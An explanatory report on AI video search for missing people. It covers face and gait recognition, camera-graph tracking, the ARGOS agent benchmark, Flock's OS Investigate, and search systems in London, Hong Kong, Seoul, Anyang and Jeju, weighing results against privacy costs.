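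Posture and clothing can also hide the face. Many frail people walk stooped and look at the ground, and a confused person in winter may be wearing a hood. The picture of the man in Anyang, taken from behind, was useless for face matching. Grother's successful matches with a tilted head came from photographs in which the face was at least visible.

Families can help at the end of the search, however. Grother notes that algorithms are far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, but that people may do better with someone they know well. An officer who has never met the missing woman would have trouble choosing between eight blurry candidates, but her daughter could probably do it at a glance, and showing her a few images takes little effort.

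### Recognising people by their walk

Gait recognition identifies people by how they move. Software cuts the walker's outline out of each frame, and a model turns the sequence of outlines into an embedding. The method works from behind and at distances where a face is a few pixels wide, so in principle it could identify people when face matching can't.

Gait recognition is much less accurate outside the laboratory. GaitBase, a standard research model from 2023, was tested on CASIA-B, a set of indoor recordings of 124 volunteers. It ranked the right person first 97.6% of the time when the volunteers walked normally and 77.4% when they wore coats. The figure was 64.6% on Gait3D, recorded by a supermarket's own cameras, and 60.1% on GREW, recorded by hundreds of cameras in public places. Newer models do better, but in these tests they search among at most a few thousand people, far fewer than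 a city's cameras record in a day.

A family would also need to supply a video of the person walking, ideally from several sides, and illness or slippers can change how someone walks. Gait is probably more useful once police have a confirmed sighting, because software can then use the person's walk in that footage, along with their clothing, to look for them on other cameras.

### Live face search in four cities

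Police in Tampa, Florida, tried live face search in a nightlife district soon after the attacks of September 2001 and dropped it after a backlash. American cities avoided it for most of the next 25 years, according to Jay Stanley of the ACLU. Four places now show that cities can set it up in very different ways.

London's Metropolitan Police park vans with cameras on busy streets and compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist drawn up for that operation. Under the policy in force in 2025, the software immediately deletes the face data of anyone who doesn't match, and officers delete the watchlist within a day. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) counts 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. Its *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* (2026) puts total arrests above 2,100 and reports 12 false alerts among more than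 three million faces in a year, or about one in 250,000. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that ten people were falsely flagged in the year to September 2025, eight of them black, and that none were arrested as a result.

These low numbers suggest a strict threshold. They don't measure how many wanted people walked past without an alert, because nobody knows who those people were. Finding that out requires a trial in which volunteers on the watchlist walk through the crowd.

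The yield also depends heavily on who is on the list and where the cameras are. *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, reports that British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at busy London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones. The Metropolitan Police made roughly one arrest for every 3,000 faces, a rate that would have led to about a hundred arrests at the stations. A search for one missing person would have results more like those of the station trial, because nearly everyone scanned would be someone else.

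In Croydon, south London, the police replaced the vans with cameras on lampposts and buildings from October 2025 to March 2026. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports 173 arrests in 24 operations, one every 35 minutes. That is about a hundred hours of searching in six months, or four hours per operation. The cameras stayed up throughout but searched only during operations, so on most days they would not have detected a patient who wandered past. Crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with a year earlier, but without a similar area for comparison it's hard to say how much the cameras contributed.

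In 2025, *The Washington Post* revealed that New Orleans police had secretly relied on live face recognition from a private camera network, although a city ordinance prohibited it. The operator, Project NOLA, had about 200 cameras with the software, which sent alerts to officers' phones. The programme was thought to have paused, but *A city's push for facial recognition on public buses ignites debate* (McMurray, 2026) reports that Stanley published emails in May 2026 indicating that it was still running in some form. A private group that runs the cameras can also hold the watchlist and the footage. A city's limits on its police don't automatically apply to that group, and outsiders find it hard to learn who is on the list or how long the group keeps the data.

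Hong Kong has by far the largest of the four systems. Police there launched the SmartView camera network in 2024 and switched on face recognition across it on 16 November 2026. The Standard's *Police to add AI facial recognition to Smart View CCTV system* (2026) puts the first phase at more than 10,000 cameras and the target at about 60,000 by 2028. An AFP report published by Noovo Info, *Hong Kong active la reconnaissance faciale par IA sur son réseau* (2026), says only that police have installed more than 5,000. The first shopping malls could connect their cameras by the end of the year, according to *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme* (2026).

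Hong Kong police say a main purpose of their AI camera system, alongside tackling crime, is finding missing people, especially those with dementia. They also expect it to help find children lost in crowds. *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (Zhao, 2026) quotes a police statement that adds national security and public order to these purposes. CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026) reports that the software also monitors crowds and reads number plates. A senior officer told The Standard that the system would add "thousands of eyes" around the clock and reduce the work of reviewing old footage, which suggests that it searches both live and recorded video.

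An officer of at least inspector rank must approve use of the technology, and police keep data for up to 180 days, according to The Star's *Hong Kong police to enable AI facial recognition on CCTV network* (2026). Police say an officer reviews whatever the software flags before anyone acts on it. For a family searching for a missing person, this design has clear advantages over London's vans because it covers much of the city and can search back to the day the person vanished. But police may also hold records on everyone else for up to six months.

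Kansas City, Missouri, planned a smaller system with better-placed cameras, since riders board a bus one at a time, a metre or two from the lens. The city's transit authority wanted to compare their faces with a list of missing people, banned riders and people wanted by law enforcement, starting with nine buses and perhaps growing to 30. The supplier, SafeSpace Global, had never run its software on public transport. It began by alerting nursing homes when residents left the building, which is an easier task because the list of residents is short, their photos are recent and there are only a few doors to watch.

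The cameras missed their spring 2026 launch, partly because the state of Missouri withheld money over the face recognition. In late June the authority still hoped to start in the autumn, according to *Kansas City bus agency wants to use AI facial recognition* (Hawley-Bates, 2026). Later that summer, a new commissioner said staff had told the board that the programme was suspended and no bus had AI cameras, according to *Activists Double Down Against Kansas City AI Bus Spy Cameras* (2026), a post on the local politics blog Tony's Kansas City. In August, *While Cutting Buses for the Poor, KCATA Signed a Secret Deal* (Sorrell, 2026) described a signed contract that renews automatically and gives the company rights to riders' faces, video and voices. The commissioner's and Sorrell's accounts may both be accurate, since an agency can suspend a programme without ending the contract.

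Under the plan McMurray describes, the system would discard the face data of riders who match nobody. SafeSpace's chief executive said that it "just captures the face and goes away". But the authority would archive the ordinary video for up to five years. Anyone with access to that archive and a face-matching program could extract the face data again, so deleting it protects riders only as long as nobody does this.

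## Following a person between cameras and through other records

A search by clothing or face returns separate sightings, each with a camera and a time. Searchers want to join these into a route to see which way the person was heading and where to look next. In *Flock Exposes Its AI-Enabled Surveillance Cameras*, the security expert Bruce Schneier relays an account of watching live streams from Flock's cameras. One camera followed a man on rollerblades along a bike path in Brookhaven, Georgia, and minutes later he appeared on another camera further down the path. People link such sightings without thinking because the place, the delay and the rollerblades all fit, but software has to check each of these explicitly.

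### The camera graph

A camera graph is a map of which cameras a person can walk between, with a minimum, typical and maximum travel time for each walk. The software treats a sighting at a second camera as possibly the same person only if the time between the two sightings falls within that range.

Suppose a camera outside a pharmacy records a missing woman in a red coat at 14:00. The graph around it looks like this, with times in minutes:

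| From | To | Minimum | Typical | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | Bridge | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Pharmacy | Market | 6 | 8 | 15 |
| Bridge | Station | 5 | 7 | 14 |
| Market | Station | 12 | 15 | 25 |

A search for red coats returns five later sightings: the bridge at 14:01 and 14:05, the market at 14:07 and 14:40, and the station at 14:13. The software drops the 14:01 sighting because nobody walks to the bridge in one minute, and the 14:40 sighting because 40 minutes is far over the maximum for the market. The bridge at 14:05 and the market at 14:07 both fit, but they can't both be her unless she ran. The station sighting came eight minutes after the bridge sighting, which is within range, but only six minutes after the market sighting, and that walk takes at least 12. So if the woman at the station is the right one, she crossed the bridge. If she is someone else in a red coat, the market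 is still possible, so officers should go to the station without ruling out the market.

The maximum is a much weaker test than the minimum. A confused person may sit on a bench for half an hour, so the woman at the market at 14:40 could still be her. For a missing patient, it would be sensible to ignore the maximum, or at least rank slow journeys lower instead of deleting them. The minimum fails if the person travels by bus or car.

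Both tests also need accurate clocks. If the bridge camera runs two minutes slow, the 14:01 sighting happened at 14:03 and was possible after all. *Refer-CityFlow and M3Track* (2026) presents a system that follows vehicles from a written description and corrects for this problem by estimating the time difference between cameras from matched samples. The user can also name one camera and a time window, and the system then keeps only routes that appear on that camera in that window, with no time limit on the other cameras. A family that knows roughly when their mother passed the pharmacy could supply the camera and time window.

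### ARGOS: questioning a witness with a graph to hand

Kim and colleagues built ARGOS, published in April 2026, to test whether an AI agent can find someone by questioning a witness and checking the answers against a camera graph. The footage comes from 16-camera networks in a factory and on a university campus. The gallery holds 1,273 people, each labelled with 24 attributes, who appear on an average of 5.9 cameras.

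The researchers built the graphs from records of how people in the footage moved. Some links join cameras with overlapping views, where the travel time is close to zero. These cameras form a zone, such as a warehouse with four cameras. Other links join cameras on either side of a door or passage, less than two seconds' walk apart, and the rest join cameras separated by longer walks of seconds to minutes. The factory graph has 110 links and the campus graph has 149.

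There are 2,691 tasks of three kinds. In the 989 "who" tasks, the agent reads a finished conversation with a witness and picks out the person described. In the 550 "where" tasks, the witness names a zone and the agent asks questions to narrow down the location, such as whether the person was indoors. In the 1,152 "when" tasks, the witness reports two sightings at different places and rough times, and the agent can call a tool that removes everyone whose journey does not fit the graph. In one example, a single call removed 16 of 19 candidates and the agent found its target in three turns. Without the tool, the same agent failed after using all 20 of its turns.

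The witness is a program whose answers are always true, but it can describe only the target's apparent gender and the colours of the upper and lower clothing. The agent has no information about this limit, so it can waste a turn asking about a bag.

The main measure for the "where" and "when" tasks is turn-weighted success, which rewards an agent for being right and for being quick:

TWS = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *s*ᵢ · *τ*ᵢ* / max(*τ*ᵢ, *τ*ᵢ*)

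Here *N* is the number of tasks, *s*ᵢ is 1 if the agent names the right person and 0 otherwise, *τ*ᵢ is the number of turns it took, and *τ*ᵢ* is the fewest turns needed. If a task needs two turns, an agent that names the right person in two turns scores 1, one that does so in five turns scores 0.4, and one that names the wrong person scores 0.

The best scores were 0.383 on "where", by Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.590 on "when", by GPT-5.2. The same two agents named the right person in 76.0% and 88.2% of those tasks, but their scores were lower because they took more turns than necessary, nearly seven instead of two when they succeeded on "where". Accuracy is the more useful measure in an emergency, since a few extra questions to a witness take perhaps a minute. All four models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

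Most of the accuracy on the "when" tasks came from the graph. Without the time-checking tool, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 80.6% to 31.0%, and with no tools at all it was 11.4%. Removing the model's planning instead lowered accuracy only to 76.9%, though the search took about twice as many turns. A city could therefore get much of the benefit for this kind of question from simple software that checks travel times, without a language model directing the search. Planning mattered far more on the "where" tasks, as accuracy fell from 74.5% to 47.6% without it.

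On the "when" tasks, 91% of GPT-4o's failures were wrong answers, whereas 46% of GPT-5.2's came from running out of turns. Both kinds of failure score zero, but police would much prefer an agent that runs out of turns, since a wrong answer can send officers to the wrong place.

The test probably makes the graph look more accurate than it is. The permitted travel times and the tasks both come from tracking records of the same footage, so the right person's travel time should nearly always fall within the permitted range. On a real street, the software will sometimes rule out the right person.

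### Where two cameras see the same spot

When two cameras' views overlap, geometry can exclude candidates before the software compares anyone's appearance. A pixel in the first camera's image corresponds to a straight line of sight running out into the street. The second camera sees that line from another angle, as a line across its own picture, and the person must be somewhere on it. This relationship is called epipolar geometry. Let *x* be the position of a person's feet in the first image, *x*′ the position of a candidate's feet in the second, and *F* a 3-by-3 matrix that depends on where the cameras are and what lenses they have. The candidate's distance in pixels from the line is

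*d* = |*x*′ᵀ *F* *x*| / √(*a*² + *b*²),  where (*a*, *b*, *c*) = *F* *x*

A large *d* means that the two images can't show the same person.

A method from the Institute of Science Tokyo and the electronics company NEC first follows people within each camera's view, then uses the distance to discard impossible pairings, and chooses among the rest by appearance. This order makes sense for a crowd of commuters in dark coats, who look alike but stand in different places. The method needs no new training for each site, according to Science Tokyo's *Improving identity-tracking across multiple cameras with geometry and appearance* (2026), but it does require the geometry of the cameras. If an operator turns or zooms one of them, *F* changes and has to be recalculated.

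The gains in accuracy were small. The researchers used IDF1, a score out of 100 for how consistently software keeps each person under one identity. Their method scored 65.48 on the MMPTrack benchmark, against 62.30 for MCTR, a rival multi-camera tracker. On the CAMPUS benchmark, it scored 47.37, against 44.72 for a tracker that treats each camera separately. Dense crowds limit the method, because it can't match someone whom the detector missed. The geometry applies only where views overlap, so between two street cameras 150 metres apart, the software has to rely on travel times and clothing.

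### How one wrong match spreads

Software reconstructs a person's route by linking matches between cameras, so an early mistake can make every later match wrong. *CoWeave* (2026) measures this on MTMMC, the recordings from which ARGOS takes its footage. In one case, two people in similar clothes walk together past three cameras. At the second camera they arrive side by side, seen from behind, and the software swaps them, storing each person's picture under the other's identity. At the third camera, each person resembles the pictures stored under the wrong identity, so the swap continues.

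Four published trackers gave a known identity to the wrong person in 5.9% to 8.3% of cases where someone reappeared on a new camera. If errors were independent, a tracker with the lowest rate would get through ten reappearances without this error only 54% of the time. Accuracy declined similarly in the recordings, where GMT, the best of the four, kept only 67.0% of people correctly identified through their next 30 observations.

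If a missing woman is out with a friend, seeing the two together again is good evidence that this is the right pair, but it doesn't show which of them is which. CoWeave, the tracker the paper proposes, counts such evidence only if it favours one way of assigning the two identities over the other. It also stores each sighting with a probability for each person it might show, and revises these probabilities as new footage comes in. When the researchers replayed 100 wrong assignments, the software had the right identity by the 30th later observation in 69 cases with revision and in none without it.

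The tracker can also leave a sighting unresolved. Its loss function gives a wrong identity a penalty of 1 and an unresolved sighting a penalty of 0.35, so in a simple case it assigns an identity only if it estimates at least a 65% chance that the identity is correct. With these changes, the error rate at arrivals fell to 2.5%, and 82.1% of people stayed correctly identified through 30 observations. A police system could use the same rule with a different penalty for unresolved sightings. Investigators with no other lead may want to see a 40% match, provided the screen shows that probability.

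### From a campus to a city

Tests in a factory and on a campus leave out most of the difficulties of following someone across a city. Nobody in the campus graph boards a bus, and the people in the footage are a fixed group. The typical person appears on more than a third of the cameras, so the software gets many chances to find them again. ARGOS also checks only journeys between directly linked cameras. In a city, a parked van may hide someone from the next three cameras, and the software would have to estimate the time for several walks in a row, with the uncertainty growing at each one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the graph on a city-wide network.

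Many other tests are even smaller. *ModTrack* (2026) describes WildTrack, a standard set of recordings, as covering an area of 12 by 36 metres with seven cameras. WildTrack's 400 frames amount to 200 seconds of video.

Building the graph would take a lot of data. Seoul has 123,000 cameras across 605 square kilometres, or about 203 per square kilometre. If each camera were linked only to the roughly 25 others within 200 metres, the graph would have about three million links, and each would need enough observed walks to estimate its travel times. Police could estimate the times from a street map instead. *SPOT!* (Noh, Park and Hwang, 2025) takes this approach with cars. The software divides the roads into points a metre apart and marks where each camera's view begins and ends. When a car leaves one view, the software uses its speed and heading to explore the possible turns at each junction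 and list the cameras where it is most likely to appear next. The researchers report that the software predicts the next camera accurately, but they tested it only in a simulated city. Pedestrians are harder to predict because they can turn around or cut through a park or a shop.

### Why the first minutes matter

Someone who leaves home on foot in Seoul at 5 km/h could be anywhere within 2.5 kilometres after 30 minutes, a circle of 19.6 square kilometres with about 4,000 cameras. After an hour the circle has about 16,000. These are upper limits, because streets rarely run straight towards the edge of the circle. On a perfect street grid, the reachable area is a diamond about 64% as large as the circle. For an older person walking at 3 km/h, the circle would contain about 1,400 cameras after half an hour.

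The amount of video to search grows even faster than the number of cameras. A camera two kilometres from the door matters only from the 24th minute, when the person could first have reached it. If *ρ* is the number of cameras per square kilometre, *v* the walking speed and *t* the time since the person left, adding up the relevant footage over the whole circle gives

hours of video = ⅓ · π · *ρ* · *v*² · *t*³

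With a 30-minute delay this is about 670 hours of video, and doubling the delay to an hour multiplies it by eight, to about 5,300. Software can search all of this in seconds using an index prepared in advance, but the longer delay still means roughly eight times as many people who could produce a false match.

A confirmed sighting gives the search a new starting place and time. If a camera records the person 25 minutes after they left, then five minutes later they are within about 420 metres of that camera, and searchers need to check about 110 cameras instead of 4,000. The best strategy is therefore usually to work outwards from the door, starting with the hundred or so cameras within 400 metres, finding the first sighting, and using the graph to choose the next cameras. Searching the whole circle is worthwhile only if searchers lose the trail.

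### Records that fill the gaps

Between cameras, other records can supply a position or a direction.

Phone location is the most direct of these other records. A phone company can estimate where a phone is from the masts it connects to, and the phone's own satellite positioning is usually more precise. A position accurate to within 200 metres would cut the search in Seoul to about 25 cameras. This works only if the person is carrying a phone that is switched on, and many people with dementia aren't. In the United States, the Constitution also limits police use of such records.

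A transit card records when and where its owner boards, and in some cities where they get off. These records are especially useful with a camera graph, because someone on a bus can reach the next camera sooner than the graph's minimum walking time allows. A single tap at a gate can move the search from the area around the house to a station across the city. Ticket records take longer to get than video if a separate transport company holds them, and they don't cover passengers who pay in cash.

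Drones can follow someone through places with no fixed cameras. SlashGear's *Flock Cameras Capture A Whole Lot More Than Your License Plate Number* describes a Flock service that responds to 911 calls by launching a drone that can follow a person or car at up to 60 miles an hour. While the drone keeps the person in view, no one has to match images from different cameras. But the drone needs a starting location, so it is most useful after a recent sighting.

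Plate readers can sometimes follow a car without its plate. Flock's software builds what the company calls a vehicle signature from details such as make, colour and damage, according to BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates*. To get from the car to a person, police need other records. 404 Media's *License Plate Reader Company Flock Is Building a Massive People Lookup Tool* drew on leaked audio in which Flock described Nova, a product that would let officers "jump from LPR [licence plate reader] to person" using people-lookup tools, data brokers and data from breaches.

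Police can also use the records to see who travels together. The ACLU points to Flock's "Convoy Search", which finds vehicles that often appear together on camera, and argues that such tools generate suspicion instead of helping police investigate it. Schneier (2026) notes in *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* that the idea is older than AI. The US National Security Agency used phone location data to find phones that were regularly near each other, and anyone with broad access to such data could do the same.

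When a child is abducted, a second car that keeps appearing near the suspect's may be the best lead there is, but many cars appear near each other by coincidence. SlashGear reports that Oakland's 293 plate readers made more than 638 million reads in 2025, which averages about four a minute for each reader. At that rate, software that links two cars whenever they pass the same camera within two minutes of each other would link a car to about 17 others at each reader, on average. A driver who passes ten readers in a day could be linked to as many as 170 cars, nearly all of them driven by strangers. Requiring repeated meetings removes most of these links, but not those between neighbours who take the same road to work at the same time each morning. Meetings in several distant places, at odd hours, are much better evidence than many meetings on one commute.

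### Flock's OS Investigate

In August 2026 WIRED described a Flock tool that combines these records and lets officers search them in ordinary language. Flock first called it Nightshift and now calls it OS Investigate. WIRED's reporters, working with a security researcher who uses the name Buchodi, reconstructed it from files exposed through Flock's login pages. They could see its forms and ready-made prompts but could not use it. According to The Next Web's summary of their findings, *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*, the tool can connect vehicle scans with police case files, arrest records, 911 logs, ballistics results and commercial identity databases. Starting from a plate, it can add names, addresses, relatives, phone numbers and online accounts.

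Gizmodo's *Flock's New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates* reports 69 ready-made prompts, each of which officers can edit. Some fit the kind of search described so far, such as entering a plate to find which vehicles were seen near it. But 19 of the prompts WIRED examined look for patterns, and 14 of those need no plate, name or physical description. For those 14, the officer enters only a place, a time period and a type of movement, and the tool lists the matching people or vehicles.

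One such prompt is meant to find likely witnesses by listing the vehicles seen most often in a neighbourhood over the past 14 days. The tool leaves out buses, large lorries, trailers and business-owned vans, so mostly private cars remain. In a residential area, the list will consist largely of residents, ordered by how much they drive. Another prompt flags vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days, a pattern that fits both a shoplifting crew and a family shopping for a sofa. A third is for finding people arrested more than twice in two years, mapping their homes and generating a detailed "workup" on three of them.

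Like FreeForm, the tool can also search for people from a physical description alone, within an area the officer draws on a map, according to Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people*. That is a sensible way to start looking for a missing patient, and a witness prompt could help find a driver who passed the patient on a country road. But the form does little to distinguish such a search from any other. It has a field for a reason, but Gizmodo reports that the entry apparently need not have any particular length or detail.

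Chad Marlow, an ACLU lawyer, told WIRED that officers could search for crimes without a specific suspicion, and that the wording of a prompt can "lead the AI" towards finding them. Asking the tool to find a criminal pattern may produce a different answer from asking whether there is one. Noel Pichardo, a former officer who reviewed the software, said it shows that Flock "literally tracks people", although the company has long told the public that its cameras can't. A serving officer told WIRED that the search for witnesses made him "slightly uncomfortable" but that police need every tool available.

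Flock replied that it is still testing OS Investigate with a few police partners, that the tool is separate from its plate readers, and that the version it ends up selling may differ. It did not deny that the tool has these features. Flock also said the tool helps investigators work across information their agencies can already access. That may be accurate for each record separately, but the ready-made prompts let an officer combine records without having a particular person or car in mind. It is uncertain how far the tool would go in practice, because WIRED could not see the model's instructions or the checks on Flock's servers, which may block some requests that the forms allow.

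## Use in emergencies and what it achieved

Not every emergency requires responders to find a particular person. Sometimes a head count or a water level is enough, and software can supply either without telling individuals apart.

| Emergency | What responders must know first | Does this require identifying anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing person | The last sighting and the direction of travel | Yes, the person they are looking for |
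| Attacker at large | Where the attacker is now, and whether there are others | No name needed, but software must tell the attacker from everyone else |
| Evacuation | Which streets are still occupied and which roads are open | No, until a relative reports someone missing |
| Building collapse | How many people were inside, and where | Not for the digging, but a list of names shows when to stop |
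| Crowd crush | How many people there are per square metre, and whether the number is rising | No |

### Crowds, floods and falls

On 29 October 2022 a crush in a narrow alley killed 159 people in Itaewon, a nightlife district of Seoul. The city government then introduced cameras with software that estimates how closely people are standing and warns officials when the figure gets too high. A common method uses a model that gives every pixel a small number, trained so that the numbers across one person add up to about 1. If *D*(*x*) is the number at pixel *x* and *A* is the ground area in view, then

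density = (1/*A*) Σₓ *D*(*x*)

If 1,000 people are in an alley 40 metres long and 4 metres wide (160 square metres), there are just over six people per square metre, and they can hardly choose where they move. The software computes no embedding for anyone, so it leaves nothing that an officer could later search. This protection disappears if the same cameras also feed a person-search index.

A warning helps only if someone acts on it. On the night of the Itaewon crush, police received eleven emergency calls about the crowd, the first more than three and a half hours before people died. An automatic warning can at least reach several agencies at once. Jeju, South Korea's largest island, planned such a system for the streets around its city hall. According to the government's smart-city website, smartcity.go.kr (2023), the software would use existing traffic cameras and send alerts to the police,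 the fire service and electronic signs on nearby roads.

Flood monitoring doesn't need identities either. South Korea's interior ministry is introducing software that detects the extent of flooding from street cameras and colour-codes the danger, and it sends underpass closures to drivers' navigation apps. The newspaper Seoul Shinmun (서울신문) also reports in *침수 위험·유괴 의심 상황, AI가 실시간 대응 나선다* (2026) that the ministry is developing a model to help prevent child abductions. That model would have to judge how particular people behave.

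Seoul is spending 27.1 billion won on cameras that use generative AI to describe scenes. The cameras have detected possible fires and a person who had fallen, according to OECD's *Seoul Deploys Generative AI CCTV to Enhance Urban Safety* (2026), an entry in an incident database whose summaries are written by AI. An ambulance can be sent to someone who has fallen without identifying them.

### Seoul's search system

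Seoul's system for finding missing people began in the Gangnam district in 2022 and spread to other districts. Songpa had a trial version by June 2023, when the city's police commission visited it (smartcity.go.kr). Geumcheon followed in October 2024 and let police officers use the system directly online, according to Asia Economy's *AI CCTV Finds Missing Persons!*. The last five of the 25 districts were due to join in 2026, which would put all of the city's 123,000 cameras in one searchable network.

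Mapo, a district in the west of the city, set up its version for 200 million won (about $140,000). The system went into full operation in August 2025 after a trial in July. Results go automatically to the city's camera centre and the police emergency control room. Asia Economy's *Mapo District Uses AI Rapid Search System to Locate Missing Dementia Patients* reports that the software traced one missing person's movements in near real time during the trial, but not whether that led to a rescue.

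Linking the districts' camera networks matters because missing people can cross district boundaries, where each control room's coverage ends. In October 2024 a man in his 80s with dementia went missing in Gangbuk, in northern Seoul. Police messaged the neighbouring districts, and control-room staff in Dobong followed him on their own cameras until rescuers reached him, according to Asia Economy's *Dobong-gu CCTV Integrated Control Center's Efforts Lead to Miraculous Reunion*. The staff appear to have tracked him by eye. A shared network would let one operator follow a missing person without waiting for another district to read a message.

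Since 2022 the city has used its system in about 1,600 cases, according to a city count published by SmartCitiesWorld. That averages about one a day in a city of more than nine million people. The count includes missing-person searches and "other investigations". It shows that police use the software regularly, but not how many searches succeeded. The city plans to extend the system further into criminal investigations.

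### Anyang by the clock

Anyang's city government built its system, AID, with the National Police Agency and the Korea Institute of Science and Technology, a state research institute. AID followed a research project on identifying missing children, which the city tested on its streets until 2023. The partners finished AID in December 2024, and police began trying it at several stations around the country.

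The first success was the June 2025 search for the man in the grey T-shirt. At 1:24 a.m., a caller told police that the man had sent a message suggesting he meant to end his life, then switched off his phone. Officers went to the phone's last location, found him at home with his family, decided he was in no immediate danger and left. Soon the family called to say he was gone again. Police gave AID his photo and a description of his clothes and limited the search to the streets around his home. It found him on video from a nearby park, and officers reached him within three hours of the first call.

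*In a first in South Korea, AI locates missing person* (Shin, 2025) reports that police said a manual search could have taken more than ten hours. That is about right for one person watching every camera, since a hundred cameras with an hour and a half of video each would take over nine hours at sixteen times normal speed. But officers looking for a distressed man on foot would probably have checked the nearest park long before that. They had already found him once that night from his phone's location, without searching any video.

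The search for the 88-year-old man on 3 October 2025 has a clearer timeline. His family reported him missing at about 7:00, on the first morning of the Chuseok holiday. Operators searched with the picture from the lift camera, and according to the city, the software had established his route and last known movement by 7:05. Police then checked cameras near that spot and saw that he had entered an apartment complex in the Hogye-dong neighbourhood. Officers searched its car park and underground levels. At 10:04 they found him crouching in a corner of the basement machine room, shivering from the cold. Firefighters looked after him, and he returned to his family without serious harm.

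The search lasted 184 minutes, of which the video search took about five. The city's account, as reported by Asia Business Daily, could also mean that 7:05 is the time shown on the last clip of him and that the software finished somewhat later. Either way, people probably spent most of the time walking through a building and opening doors. Faster software would hardly shorten a search like this one, but a caretaker with the keys or a camera at the basement door might save an hour.

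### What would have happened without AI

Without the software, staff would have followed the man from camera to camera, as the Dobong operators seem to have done. The lift camera showed when he left and what he was wearing, which would have helped them start. If he passed ten cameras on the way to the apartment complex and staff needed five minutes to find him on each, the tracing would have taken 50 minutes instead of five. Officers would then have found him at about 10:50, if the rest had gone the same way. The 45-minute delay could have seriously harmed a frail man in an unheated basement, or it could have made no difference.

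The estimate changes if the staff had lost his trail. A manual search can then stall for hours, while software checks every camera within reach. Staff are more likely to lose a trail when the report comes late, when nobody knows which door the person used, or when the person took a bus. The benefit therefore probably ranges from saving less than an hour to finding someone who would otherwise not be found, and one success isn't enough to tell where in that range a case falls.

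Geumcheon's officials justify searching quickly by pointing out that the chance of finding a vulnerable person falls sharply after 3 to 24 hours. Part of that decline must come from easy cases ending early, such as a child found at a neighbour's house within the hour, and the cases still open after a day were often harder from the start. A faster search surely helps when someone is out in the cold, but the decline overstates how much.

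### Jeju's record

Jeju has published how many searches its system supported and how many people it found. Police enter a missing person's clothing, height and belongings and request a search. The province's safety department approves the request, and the camera control centre runs it at any hour. The software searches 19,734 cameras in about ten seconds, according to Seoul Shinmun's *“빨간 옷 영상 입력하자마자”… CCTV 1만 9000여대 10초 만에 실종자 찾아냈다* (2026). The national government provided 3.5 billion won to build and test the system.

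Between June 2024 and October 2026 the system supported police searches for 286 missing people. The Jeju newspaper Halla Ilbo (한라일보), in *제주서 인공지능으로 실종자 29명 찾았다* (2026), credits it with finding 26 of them in the body of the article and 29 in the headline. Seoul Shinmun says it contributed to finding 29, so the two figures may reflect the difference between finding someone and helping to find them. Both are about one in ten of the people searched for.

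That figure is lower than one would expect from the Anyang stories, but it doesn't mean the software failed 90% of the time. Many of the other 257 or more people may have come home on their own or answered their phones. Some may have been in the hills or the sea, where no street camera could have filmed them. Police may also request a video search mainly when easier methods have failed, which would leave the software with the hard cases. To judge the software fairly, one would need to know how many of the 286 passed a working camera and how many of those it missed.

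Use of the system has also fallen. It supported 105 searches in the last seven months of 2024, or 15 a month, and has supported about eight a month since. Officers may have tried the new tool widely at first and then learned where it helps, or they may equally have lost confidence in it.

The software was already in service when Jeju had a series of missing-person cases in 2026. Police falsely closed some reports, so the software could not help in those cases, and searchers later found missing people dead. Investigators detained one officer, accusing him of falsely closing two reports, and re-examined 298 cases he had handled. Jeong (정, 2026) reports in *제주경찰, 실종 298건서 25건 추가 '부적정'… 10건은 안전 확인도 안 했다* that they found 25 more he appeared to have mishandled, including ten he may have closed without checking that the person was safe.

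The delay also led to the loss of evidence. A 37-year-old had disappeared around Hallim, a town on the west coast, where 118 cameras automatically deleted their video after 30 days. The province responded by planning to keep footage for at least 60 days, although the national privacy regulator recommends no more than 30. A lawyer who had advised a human-rights group on privacy told Halla Ilbo, in *제주 실종 사건에 CCTV 보존 기간 확대… 찬반 불가피* (2026), that the cause was that the police had lost control of their own officers, and that discussing cameras could obscure this.

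The timing gives that argument some support. On 19 August police were searching the Hallim shore for a woman in her thirties who had been missing for about three months, according to Edaily's (이데일리) *제주 성인 실종, 아동의 2배…미발견만 15명 '발칵'* (2026). If this was the same person, even footage kept for 60 days would have been deleted before that search. Keeping it that long would have helped only if police had started about a month earlier, and the existing rule would have been enough if they had started within the first 30 days.

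Staffing limits searches in the rest of the country too. Of 175 police stations outside the capital region, 102 have no officer who works only on missing people, while all 31 stations in Seoul have one, according to Seoul Shinmun's *[단독]“실종수사도 지역 격차”…비수도권 경찰서 60% 전담 인력 0명* (2026). South Koreans reported some 70,000 adults missing in 2025, and police ended 99.7% of those cases without a full search, according to Seoul Shinmun's *‘골든타임’ 지킬 법도 없다… 성인실종 99.7% 단순 가출 처리* (2026). Most of these adults had presumably left by choice or soon returned. The few in danger are hard to identify at the start, and a video search can't help them until an officer decides they might be in danger.

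### Alerts, drones, phones and plate readers

South Korean authorities also text descriptions of missing people to phones in the area. On 22 October 2026, a Daegu resident out for a walk saw a man in a yellow vest. A text had described a missing man in his 50s with dementia, and its photo showed him in a yellow vest with a nursing hospital's name on it. The resident checked the text again, followed the man and called the police, who returned him to his family. In three years, reports from the public led police to 2,768 missing people, according to Ham (함, 2026), in *“어? 실종 문자에서 본 사람인데”... 산책하던 시민의 눈썰미가 50대 치매 환자 구했다*.

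That is about 920 people a year across the country. Jeju's software found 11 or 12 a year in a province with about 670,000 residents. At the same rate per resident, a similar system covering all 52 million South Koreans would find between 800 and 950 a year. By this rough measure the two methods are about equally productive, so the software compares better here than it does on the one-in-ten figure. The comparison is imperfect because Jeju has many tourists, both totals depend on someone's decision about who deserves the credit, and a passer-by might otherwise have found some of the people the software found first.

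Text messages and video searches also reduce the privacy of different people. A text message shows a patient's photo, age and clothing to everyone nearby, but it requires no record of anyone else. In a video search, only a few officials see the patient's details, but the system processes images of everyone who walked past a camera.

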